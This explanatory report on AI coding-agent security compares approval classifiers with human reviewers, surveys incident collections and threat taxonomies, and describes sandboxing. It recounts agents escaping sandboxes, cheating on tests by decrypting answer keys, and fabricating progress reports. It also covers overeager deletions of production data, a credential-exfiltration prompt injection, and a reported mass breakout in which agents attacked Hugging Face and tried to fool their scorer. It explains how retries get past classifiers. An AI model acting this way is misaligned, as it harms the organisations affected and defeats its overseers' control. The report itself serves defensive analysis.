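When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns control to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. The limit matters because each retry gives the agent another chance to get past the classifier. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past it, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 43%.

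That 17% is Anthropic's own estimate, from testing the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, which are harmful steps an agent had taken to complete its user's task but that went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would have made it far more annoying to use.

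In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with tasks whose goal was clear but whose target or scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did assess and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, but a company whose engineers write vague requests should still expect a miss rate well above 17%.

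Willison objects to any use of AI as a security barrier because its decisions are not deterministic, and prefers a sandbox that enforces fixed limits. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, recommends using both AI checks and a sandbox. It argues that the main alternative to auto mode is having no checks, which many developers choose once they tire of approval prompts.

### Comparing people with the classifier

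To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

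Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so requiring their approval as well would have stopped only about one in 20 of its misses. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

If each action in a run of 1,000 independent actions has a 0.1% chance of being harmful (p = 0.001), the chance that at least one harmful action goes ahead is about 63% without review. Reviewers who block 13.6% of harmful actions reduce that chance to 58%, and a classifier that blocks 89% reduces it to 10%.

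The testers were not risking their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. An engineer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. The study's commands were also obviously dangerous from their text, which favours a classifier that judges text. Still, the gap is so wide that a company would be unwise to assume that routine approval prompts stop many dangerous commands.

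Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated each session for harm from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant a reversible action confined to the user's workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

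These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, so they do not show that one manual session in 16 causes serious harm. The flagging could also distort the comparison between modes. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include ten seriously harmful ones, and the systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session.

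Users also chose their own mode. Manual approval may look worse than it is because people kept it for their most dangerous work, or better because the most careful people preferred it. The comparison is consistent with auto mode reducing realised damage, but the testers' results are stronger evidence because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

Anthropic commissioned a further test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access and no review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 0.09% did when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks. Removing the checks therefore raised the success rate far more for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex than for the Claude models.

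The comparison between the two companies' products calls for some caution because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. These objections apply less to the comparison between Codex's two settings. Independent work later found failures of auto mode outside this test.

### Inspecting the effects before keeping them

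Both a person at an approval prompt and auto mode's classifier judge a command by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, Singapore Management University, October 2026) shows why this may not be enough. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files left over from a build. But each project defines what the command does, and in one of the paper's examples it also deletes the source code and the project's history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which files it will delete.

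Their system, Caper, runs a shell command before deciding whether to keep its effects.

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network disconnected, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It records what the command does and condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any secrets the command read.
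4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If this model approves, Caper keeps the changes and releases the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark in which an ordinary request can lead to harm. They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin was always a mistake.

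| Method | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in tasks with a hidden danger | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Agent sees its changes afterwards and can undo them | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers tested auto mode with a different company's model as the agent and another as the classifier, so its row does not describe the product as Anthropic sells it. Caper inside Claude Code used the same two models, so the difference between those two rows comes from the method of approval.

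The report of effects seems to be what helps. When the approving model in Caper worked without it, harm in the tasks with a hidden danger was 17.6%, even though the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Timing also mattered, because an agent that saw its changes only afterwards often failed to undo them. On SABER, showing the agent its changes afterwards did no better than having no approval at all, partly because a leaked secret can't be recalled.

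Caper makes agents somewhat less useful. With it, they safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% without any approval, because they refused or stopped to ask more often. Approval takes about three seconds per command.

Caper's main limitation is that a snapshot restores only the container. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume by sending a command to Railway's servers. With the network disconnected, Caper could have reported an attempted connection but not what the command would have deleted. With the network connected, the command would have deleted the volume before the approving model received any report. Caper also covers only shell commands, and a program could run harmlessly during the trial and do harm later. Neither set of tasks included an attacker trying to defeat Caper.

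### When less human approval raises the damage

How much damage human approval prevents depends on how many harmful actions reach the reviewer, what share of them the reviewer blocks, and how much damage each would have done. If any of these is close to zero, removing approval makes little difference. For instance, a harmful action in a sealed private copy does very little damage, and a tired reviewer who clicks "allow" every time blocks nothing.

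Less human approval can reduce damage if a better check takes its place. In the study of testers, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. If those rates held in real use, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to do as much harm as one under human approval. Anthropic says teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so the extra work alone would offset only a small part of the benefit.

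Damage rises when a company removes human approval and puts nothing in its place, as the two Codex settings illustrate. It can also rise when a classifier replaces a careful human reviewer. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who review carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production.

None of this changes the blast radius much. If a person or a classifier misses some harmful actions, the worst sequence of actions can still happen, even if it is much less likely.

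### The payments agent with different points of review

Suppose the payments agent has the staging password, and the staging database contains the production password, which can be used to delete records. The agent completes 10,000 tasks of 40 commands each. In one task, it attempts to delete the production records with a single, clearly dangerous command. Engineers notice any deletion at once, so a deletion costs $405,700. As before, a person reviews the finished code, which is too late to prevent the deletion.

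Only the review during the run varies in the table. The rates for routine approval and for the classifier come from the study of testers. The rate for careful approval and the costs are invented, and the time column leaves out the cost of computing.

| Review during the run | Chance the deletion goes ahead | Expected loss over 10,000 tasks | Cost of reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $405,700 | $0 |
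| A person approves every command | 86.4% | $350,500 | $111,100 |
| A classifier checks every command | 11% | $44,600 | $0 |
| A person carefully approves only commands that touch a database | 10% | $40,600 | $13,300 |

Approving every command means answering 400,000 prompts. At ten seconds each and $100 an hour, the approvals cost about $111,100 and prevent an expected loss of about $55,200, so the company would be better off without them. If one command in 100 touches a database, a person can spend two minutes reviewing each of those for about $13,300.

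Careful reviewers may block fewer than the nine in ten dangerous commands assumed in the last row. If they blocked only 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions, the expected loss would be $336,700. The review would still prevent about $69,000 of damage, roughly five times its cost. The worst outcome is still a loss of $405,700 in every row.

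## Misuse, attack and the agent's own conduct

If the payments agent deletes the production records, the company loses $405,700 whether the agent mistook them for test data, obeyed a stranger's hidden instruction or followed a resentful engineer's orders. Jha and colleagues rated the worst consequence of 21 threats at each level of autonomy and judged that all 21 could reach production at L4 and L5.

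The cause does affect how likely a failure is and which defence helps. Let p(c) be the chance that cause c leads to a failure in one task, and m(c) the average damage when it does. The expected loss per task is

Σ p(c) × m(c), summed over every cause c,

and no m(c) can exceed the blast radius. A defence aimed at one cause reduces one term of the sum, while removing a permission can reduce all of them.

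Suppose an agent deletes the production records in ten of every 10,000 tasks: five times by mistake, four times by overstepping its instructions, and once through prompt injection. A filter that stops nine in ten injections saves about $365,000 on average. Labelling the production database clearly enough to halve the mistakes saves about $1,014,000, and removing the production password prevents all ten deletions. On a project where strangers write most of what the agent reads, injections might outnumber mistakes, and the filter would then save more than the labels.

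The mix of causes also changes as models improve. Anthropic observes that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation. More capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

### Three classifications

Anthropic's article on containment divides security risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Misuse includes carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Anthropic's article on auto mode instead lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

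Jha and colleagues describe five classes of adversary. External adversaries have no legitimate access and work through text the agent reads. Compromised insiders misuse their legitimate access, or have had their accounts taken over by someone who misuses it. Compromised agents have been manipulated or are unreliable. Third-party adversaries control a service the agent uses, and supply-chain adversaries tamper with the model, its training data or the packages it installs.

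| What goes wrong | Three risks | Four causes | Five adversary classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do harm | User misuse | No match | Compromised insider |
| A well-meaning user asks for something harmful | User misuse | No match | No match |
| The agent oversteps its authority to finish a task | Model misbehaviour | Overeager behaviour | Compromised agent |
| The agent gets a fact wrong | Model misbehaviour | Honest mistake | Compromised agent |
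| The agent pursues a goal of its own | Model misbehaviour | Misaligned model | Compromised agent |
| A stranger hides instructions in a file | External attacker | Prompt injection | External adversary, then compromised agent |
| An attacker breaks into the harness | External attacker | No match | Depends on the route |

The four causes leave out a user who wants to do harm, because auto mode uses the user's messages to judge what is allowed. The three risks include such a user, but they group mistakes, overstepping and misalignment together, even though a clearer label might prevent a mistake and would do nothing about a hostile goal. The survey's term "compromised agent" is broader still, and a team that applied it to an agent that had misread a file name might waste a day looking for an intruder.

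None of the five classes covers a developer who asks an agent to disable a security check so that a build will pass. Jha and colleagues discuss this separately, as a threat that needs no adversary, and say researchers have hardly measured how often it happens.

### Overeager actions, honest mistakes and misalignment

An action is overeager if the agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic describes an honest mistake as one in which the agent misunderstands the blast radius. More exactly, the agent is wrong about a fact, and the action would have been acceptable if the agent had been right. A misaligned model, in Anthropic's sense, pursues a goal of its own. "Goal" and "understands" are shorthand here for patterns in a model's behaviour across many situations, which a single action rarely reveals.

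Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, use a definition that a program can check. An action a is overeager if

a ∉ A, and W(a) ≠ ∅ or R(a) ≠ ∅,

where A is the set of actions the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, W(a) is whatever the action changes, and R(a) is any sensitive material it reads. Nothing in the formula refers to what the agent took to be true, so it counts many honest mistakes as overeager too. A rate measured this way can't tell a company how many failures better information would have prevented.

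Qu and colleagues gave agents 76 hand-picked tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model overstepped in 3.9% of tasks with the statement and 15.8% without it. When asked to tidy a folder in one task, it deleted every file, including the only copy of some production credentials. For a different model, the statement's effect was 17.1 percentage points on the hand-picked tasks but 2.6 on a larger set that also varied other features.

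The harness made a bigger difference than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of 500 tasks when run in Claude Code with permission checks off, and in 1.1% when run in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. A company that wants fewer overeager actions may therefore gain more by changing the harness than by changing the model.

### The deleted branches

In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The user may have meant only the local branches on their own machine, but the agent listed the remote branches, which developers share through a server, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

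Anthropic attributes such a deletion both to a "misinterpreted instruction" and to an overeager model, which are different causes under the definitions above. The agent made a mistake if it thought the request covered remote branches, or thought the branches were abandoned when colleagues still needed them. It was overeager if it had enough information to see that the user meant local branches but deleted the remote ones to clean up more thoroughly. It would be misaligned if it used the clean-up as cover for another aim, such as destroying a colleague's work. The log could contain the same commands in all these cases.

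To tell them apart, a team could run the task many times and change one detail at a time.

| Change to the task | Honest mistake | Overeager action | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list shows that colleagues used the branches this week | Deletions stop | Some deletions continue | Deletions continue if they serve the other goal |
| The user writes "local branches only" | Remote deletions stop | Most remote deletions stop | Remote deletions continue when nobody seems to be watching |
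| The user asks for something unrelated | No deletions | Deletions only if the branches are in the way | Deletions may still happen |

These are predictions, and the actual results might be less clear. A misaligned model could also behave well throughout the test. But repeated runs are better evidence than asking the agent to explain its actions, for the same reason that the PocketOS agent's "confession" was weak evidence.

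Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, applied a similar method to reported incidents. They rebuilt each incident offline, then made a copy that lacked only the blamed cause. In the rebuild of the Replit deletion, the tests used the production database, while in the copy they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the production records in about half the runs of the rebuild and in none of the 15 runs of the copy. Across 108 such replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% when the blamed cause was absent.

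Wang and colleagues also added a warning after each tool output, naming the danger and its consequence, for instance that running the tests would erase the production database. This reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Sonnet 4.6. Warnings that only stated the fact or restated the rule did not prevent most of the harm. The agents seem to have had the relevant fact without working out its consequence, which is close to what Anthropic means by misunderstanding the blast radius.

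### A harmful prompt from an honest employee

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an employee could be tricked into starting an attack. The researcher emailed the employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. Claude sent the data out in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. Because the test used only one well-made prompt, it is weak evidence of how Claude responds to others.

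The employee meant no harm. Anthropic's definition of misuse includes carelessness, but classifying the case as misuse would leave out the attacker. The case also differs from ordinary prompt injection, because the employee, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow, gave it the text as its task. Anthropic calls this direct prompt injection, although its list of four causes describes injection as instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output. The survey's compromised insiders either misuse their access or have lost control of their accounts, and neither was true of this employee.

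Defences that rely on the user's intent had nothing to detect. For example, in auto mode, which Anthropic announced the following month, the classifier would have received a user's message asking for the upload, and the separate scan of tool output would have found no injected instructions.

A classifier could instead block any attempt to send credentials, whoever asks. But some legitimate tasks require sending them, and because this prompt had the contents encoded, the classifier would have to work out what the encoded text was. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the upload with egress controls or by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

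After the exercise, staff posted the prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the text up. If an agent had obeyed it there, the same text would have been an ordinary indirect injection. The class of an attack can depend on how the text reaches the agent, so a filter may miss text on one route that it would have caught on another.

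### Damage without an attacker

*The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, from the data security company Cyera, criticises security frameworks for treating failures without an attacker as edge cases. Cyera had already published a collection of such failures, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, for which Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. Halamish and Tokarev sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and then did a manual review. This left 344 cases that they call verified, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

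It is unclear what the 188 cases are, because the article describes them once as cases without an attacker and once as cases that involved production systems. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and match neither total. One example is a customer service system that exposed records through a publicly accessible database, which could happen without any action by an agent. Several others are complaints on GitHub, whose issue trackers *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) calls "inherently noisy". The article also says that PocketOS permanently lost data, although Crane had announced the recovery a month earlier.

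Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, a product for controlling agents. This doesn't make the incidents false, but Cyera has an interest in reporting a large total because it helps sell the product.

Even a flawless collection would not give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of tasks agents completed. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If use grew tenfold while reports grew fivefold, each task would be half as likely as before to lead to a report. Many failures also never become public, and Halamish and Tokarev expect leaks and excessive permissions to be especially underreported.

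Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University offer a more independent count. They checked 253 reports against the most detailed sources available, corrected 76 and found that the sources contradicted two. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 72 caused harm in real use. No attacker was involved in 62 of these 72 incidents, and only two of the 72 were prompt injections. Among 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, 88 involved an adversary and 76 were prompt injections. Demonstrated attacks are therefore unrepresentative of the harm reported so far.

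The count may still understate attacks. Wang and colleagues list ten attack campaigns separately and exclude incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner, so some deliberate misuse could not be counted. Victims may also not notice a successful injection because, as Anthropic points out, the log would contain only an authorised request. AI models assigned the labels, but one of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with the attacker and cause labels in all of them.

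Differences in how incidents come to be recorded can also make autonomy look like a cause of harm in collections like these. Among the 336 records in Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), *The Agent Incident Registry*, that involve a generative AI agent that acted, someone was harmed in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records describe flaws that researchers found or demonstrated, usually before anyone was hurt, while over half the records about autonomous agents come from attacks or failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this difference across all 487 records, the shares involving harm at the four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest, were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. They warn that their data can't establish an effect of autonomy in either direction. They also disclose that their employer sells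 agent-security products.

### Whether misalignment belongs in a threat model

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing misaligned models in practice, although it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. Some conduct reported since then is hard to call a mistake. In May the company wrote that Claude models had escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified a benchmark in order to decrypt its answer key. In July, according to Wang and colleagues, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of attempts to cheat on an impossible task.

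In all these accounts, the agents were still pursuing tasks people had given them. Under Anthropic's narrow definition of misalignment, these are extreme cases of overeager behaviour and don't contradict its statement. Some people would call a model misaligned whenever it knowingly acts against its developers' wishes, whatever its goal. Several of these cases might qualify by that standard, so much of the disagreement is about how to define misalignment.

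An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that such behaviour can begin without a hidden goal. They ran 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because a key they needed had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents used the board to ask for their key, although nobody had assigned the board to them. When the file listed a read-only archive instead, none of the 70 posted anything.

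Incident records can't show whether a misaligned model has caused harm. None of the nine root causes that Wang and colleagues use covers an agent pursuing its own goal, so a labeller would probably have put such a case under "goal overreach". Halamish and Tokarev mention an agent that invented progress reports to hide its failures, which would suggest misalignment more strongly, but they don't name the product or a victim.

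The lack of a confirmed case is not enough reason to exclude misalignment from a threat model, because likelihood belongs in the separate risk estimate. Listing imagined causes could take time away from tasks such as removing old tokens from project files, but including misalignment takes little extra work where a control limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic designed the virtual machine around Cowork partly in case Claude someday behaves in a misaligned way, and the same barrier contains mistakes.

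Misalignment matters more for controls that depend on the agent's cooperation. Auto mode, for example, tells a blocked agent not to work around the block. An overeager agent might comply, but a misaligned one would learn from the block what to avoid next time. Anthropic notes that the classifier can still stop a model that hides its reasoning if the action itself breaks a rule. A harmful plan of innocent-looking actions could get through.

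A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the payments agent completes 10,000 tasks with no sign of misalignment. If the tasks are independent and the company would recognise the signs, it can be 95% confident that the agent acts on misaligned goals in fewer than about three in 10,000 tasks. With a blast radius of $405,700, the upper limit on expected loss is still about $122 per task. Lowering that limit to less than $1 would take about 1.2 million clean tasks, and even those would prove little if the agent behaved well only when watched. With a blast radius of $100, the limit after 10,000 clean tasks would be about three cents.

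## What isolation limits and where it has failed

The payments company can cut its agent's blast radius from $405,700 to $100 by running the agent on a machine that can't connect to either database. It doesn't need to know why the agent might fail. This kind of isolation removes sequences of actions from S, the set the agent can complete, so the worst remaining sequence does less damage.

Training and classifiers only make harmful actions less likely, and repeated attempts can get past them. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. A network rule that blocks the production database works equally well on every attempt, provided that the rule is correct and the software enforcing it has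 no exploitable flaw. In 2026 several organisations discovered that their boundaries did not meet these conditions.

### Three kinds of boundary

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network. Other programs must request access from it, so the strength of a boundary depends largely on which kernel receives the agent's requests.

In a process sandbox, the agent's commands run on the computer's own kernel, which applies extra rules to them, such as blocking writes outside the project folder. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but normally shares the computer's kernel. Some containers add a user-space kernel such as gVisor, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most requests itself, so few reach the computer's kernel. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel. A program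 called a hypervisor supplies the simulated hardware and separates the VM from the real computer, known as the host.

| | Process sandbox | Container with a user-space kernel | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's code shares with the host | The kernel, and any files the rules don't protect | The real kernel, mostly through the second one | The hardware, through the hypervisor |
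| Flaw that could let the agent out | One in the rules or the shared kernel | One in the second kernel, usually followed by another in the layer beneath | One in the hypervisor or in a channel to the host |
| Main cost | Little delay, but the weakest separation | Time to start the container, and slower access to files | Time and memory to run a second operating system |
| Anthropic product that uses it | Claude Code | claude.ai | Claude Cowork |

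A stronger boundary doesn't guarantee a smaller blast radius, because every useful sandbox has deliberate openings. A VM that can write to the company's only copy of its records puts more at risk than a process sandbox limited to a scratch folder. Buyers often can't tell what the openings are. Willison (2026) praises Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes but complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation.

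### Credentials outside the sandbox

A whole sandbox can also work like McKerchar's sealed tools, in which a separate program holds the credential. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential and passes the requests on. The credential never enters the sandbox, so no command inside it can read the credential.

The service, however, receives a valid request and carries it out. If the payments company's proxy adds the staging password to every request, the agent can still wipe the staging database, and the worst outcome still costs $9,700. The proxy does prevent anyone from stealing the password and using it from another machine or after the task has ended. To limit what the agent itself can do, the proxy would also have to refuse some requests, such as deletions.

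Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the VM a single-session token with narrower permissions. Revoking that token leaves the user's own access intact. But while the token is valid, the agent can still do anything it allows.

Even from inside a VM, the agent could have deleted PocketOS's production volume if the project files contained the token and the VM could connect to Railway.

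### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a boundary for each product partly according to whether its users could judge what the agent was about to do.

claude.ai is a chat service that can also write and run code. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files disappear after the session. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so the design mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers' data apart.

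Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and needs access to a shell and the developer's files to be useful. At first it could read files freely but needed approval to write, run commands or use the network. Anthropic later added a process sandbox in which the agent can read files and write inside the project folder, but has no network access by default.

Claude Code lets developers approve exceptions to its sandbox because they can usually understand a shell command. A privileged process outside the sandbox controls whether the restrictions apply to each command. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead this process to run a command without the restrictions.

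Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users, who do general office work, to evaluate shell commands. It therefore used a VM that can access only a settings folder and the folder the user selects. Access to the selected folder can be read-only, full, or full except for deletion. In the original version, the whole agent loop ran inside the VM, and nothing outside it could grant an exception.

An earlier version of Cowork ran its agent loop inside a virtual machine (VM), so it stopped working whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution in the VM. It considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still restricts what the code can reach. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there, and administrators now decide which ones to allow. A customer who knows only that an agent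 "runs in a virtual machine" therefore still has to find out which parts of the agent run there.

### What failed around the boundaries

Anthropic reports that the standard components, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, have been dependable, while software it built around them has failed. When Cowork leaked files through an allowed domain, for example, the VM worked as intended and Anthropic's own proxy let the data out. The company attributes the difference to the years skilled attackers had spent testing the standard components before agents existed.

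A few incidents at one company don't prove a rule, but the explanation is plausible. However, a component's record is reassuring only if people have tested it in the role it now has. The component that failed at OpenAI in July was Artifactory, an established commercial product that distributes software packages. Its maker, JFrog, had not designed it to keep agents apart.

Outsiders also reported three flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026 in which Claude Code processed some of a project folder's contents before asking users whether they trusted the folder. Those contents included settings that could contain commands, so a developer who only wanted to look at a stranger's project could have run the stranger's code. Anthropic now delays this processing until the user has agreed.

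Isolation also hid activity from the people who were supposed to monitor it. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack, but it can't detect activity inside Cowork's VM. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. In the earlier formula D = L + rT, the VM reduces the damage an agent can do per hour (r) but may increase the detection delay (T). A longer delay hardly matters if the VM contains a private copy of some code, but it could matter a lot if the VM contains a live token.

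### When a boundary replaces oversight

Anthropic's argument that a tight perimeter lets people relax oversight holds only if the boundary is reliable, and it also depends on how the company uses the freedom it gains. In the table below, the payments agent tries to delete the production records once every 10,000 tasks, and a deletion costs $405,700. The failure rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Tasks | Share of attempts that succeed | Expected loss |
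|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human approval, no boundary | 10,000 | 10% | $40,600 |
| A boundary, no approval | 10,000 | 1% | $4,100 |
| The same boundary, no approval, ten times the work | 100,000 | 1% | $40,600 |
| The same, with a model that gets past the boundary more often | 100,000 | 10% | $405,700 |
| The boundary and careful approval together | 10,000 | 0.1% | $400 |

Replacing the reviewers with the boundary reduces the expected loss by 90%. But unreviewed work takes less staff time, so the company may then give the agent ten times as many tasks, which returns the loss to its original level. If a new model is also ten times as likely to get past the boundary on each task, the loss rises to ten times what it was under human approval.

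The last row assumes that the boundary and the reviewers fail independently. If an agent that passes the boundary could also avoid review, the expected loss would be about $4,100 instead of $400. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls, plus extra protection for the systems that run them.

### How capability weakens a boundary

A boundary can become less effective without anyone changing it, because a new model may be more likely to find and use its flaws. Suppose the payments agent's sandbox has an undiscovered flaw that would let an agent reach the production database. Strictly, the blast radius has always been $405,700, and the company's estimate of $100 was wrong. If the current model would find and use the flaw once in 10 million tasks, the flaw adds about four cents to the expected loss per task. If the next model would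 do so once in 10,000 tasks, the flaw adds about $41.

A model's chance of escaping isolation can jump from one version to the next because escape often requires several steps. If escape takes five independent steps, a model with a 30% chance of completing each one will escape in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts. A newer model with a 90% chance at each step will escape in about 59% of attempts. Tripling the success rate at each step therefore makes escape 243 times as likely.

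Anthropic had this kind of capability in mind when it judged the blast radius of its model Claude Mythos Preview too high for release in April 2026. It expects similarly capable models to become suitable for wider release as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards mature. The decision therefore seems to have depended on other organisations' defences as well as any sandbox Anthropic could build. Anthropic doesn't state a threshold in its article, so the judgement is hard for outsiders to check.

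Defenders can use capable models too. OpenAI now uses its own models to search its research systems for flaws, and aims to test those systems continuously. As models improve, a boundary is more likely to hold if defenders find its flaws before an agent does.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they could install software from a shared package store. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

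According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system. They also gained full control of at least one server, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI's agents could reach the internet through the package store, although OpenAI had assumed that they could not get online without a direct connection. The payments company would have found this route by listing every system its agent can trigger, as the definition of effective permissions requires, but it might still have trusted the store to block internet requests from the agent.

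OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tests ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. They also ran without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, although those monitors already covered most of OpenAI's internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this estimate probably benefits from hindsight.

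An internal team saw earlier signs in late May, when it noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about one of the tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In the July incident, agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI began to contain them on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

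Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the independent account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tests, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to include a check that OpenAI's version didn't have.

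METR took no payment and agreed on the questions with OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information. METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators relied on AI models to read most of the material and didn't examine how far the breach extended or how well the safeguards worked. Their report therefore supports the numbers of agents and messages but can't confirm OpenAI's list of what the agents reached.

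### Three breached organisations

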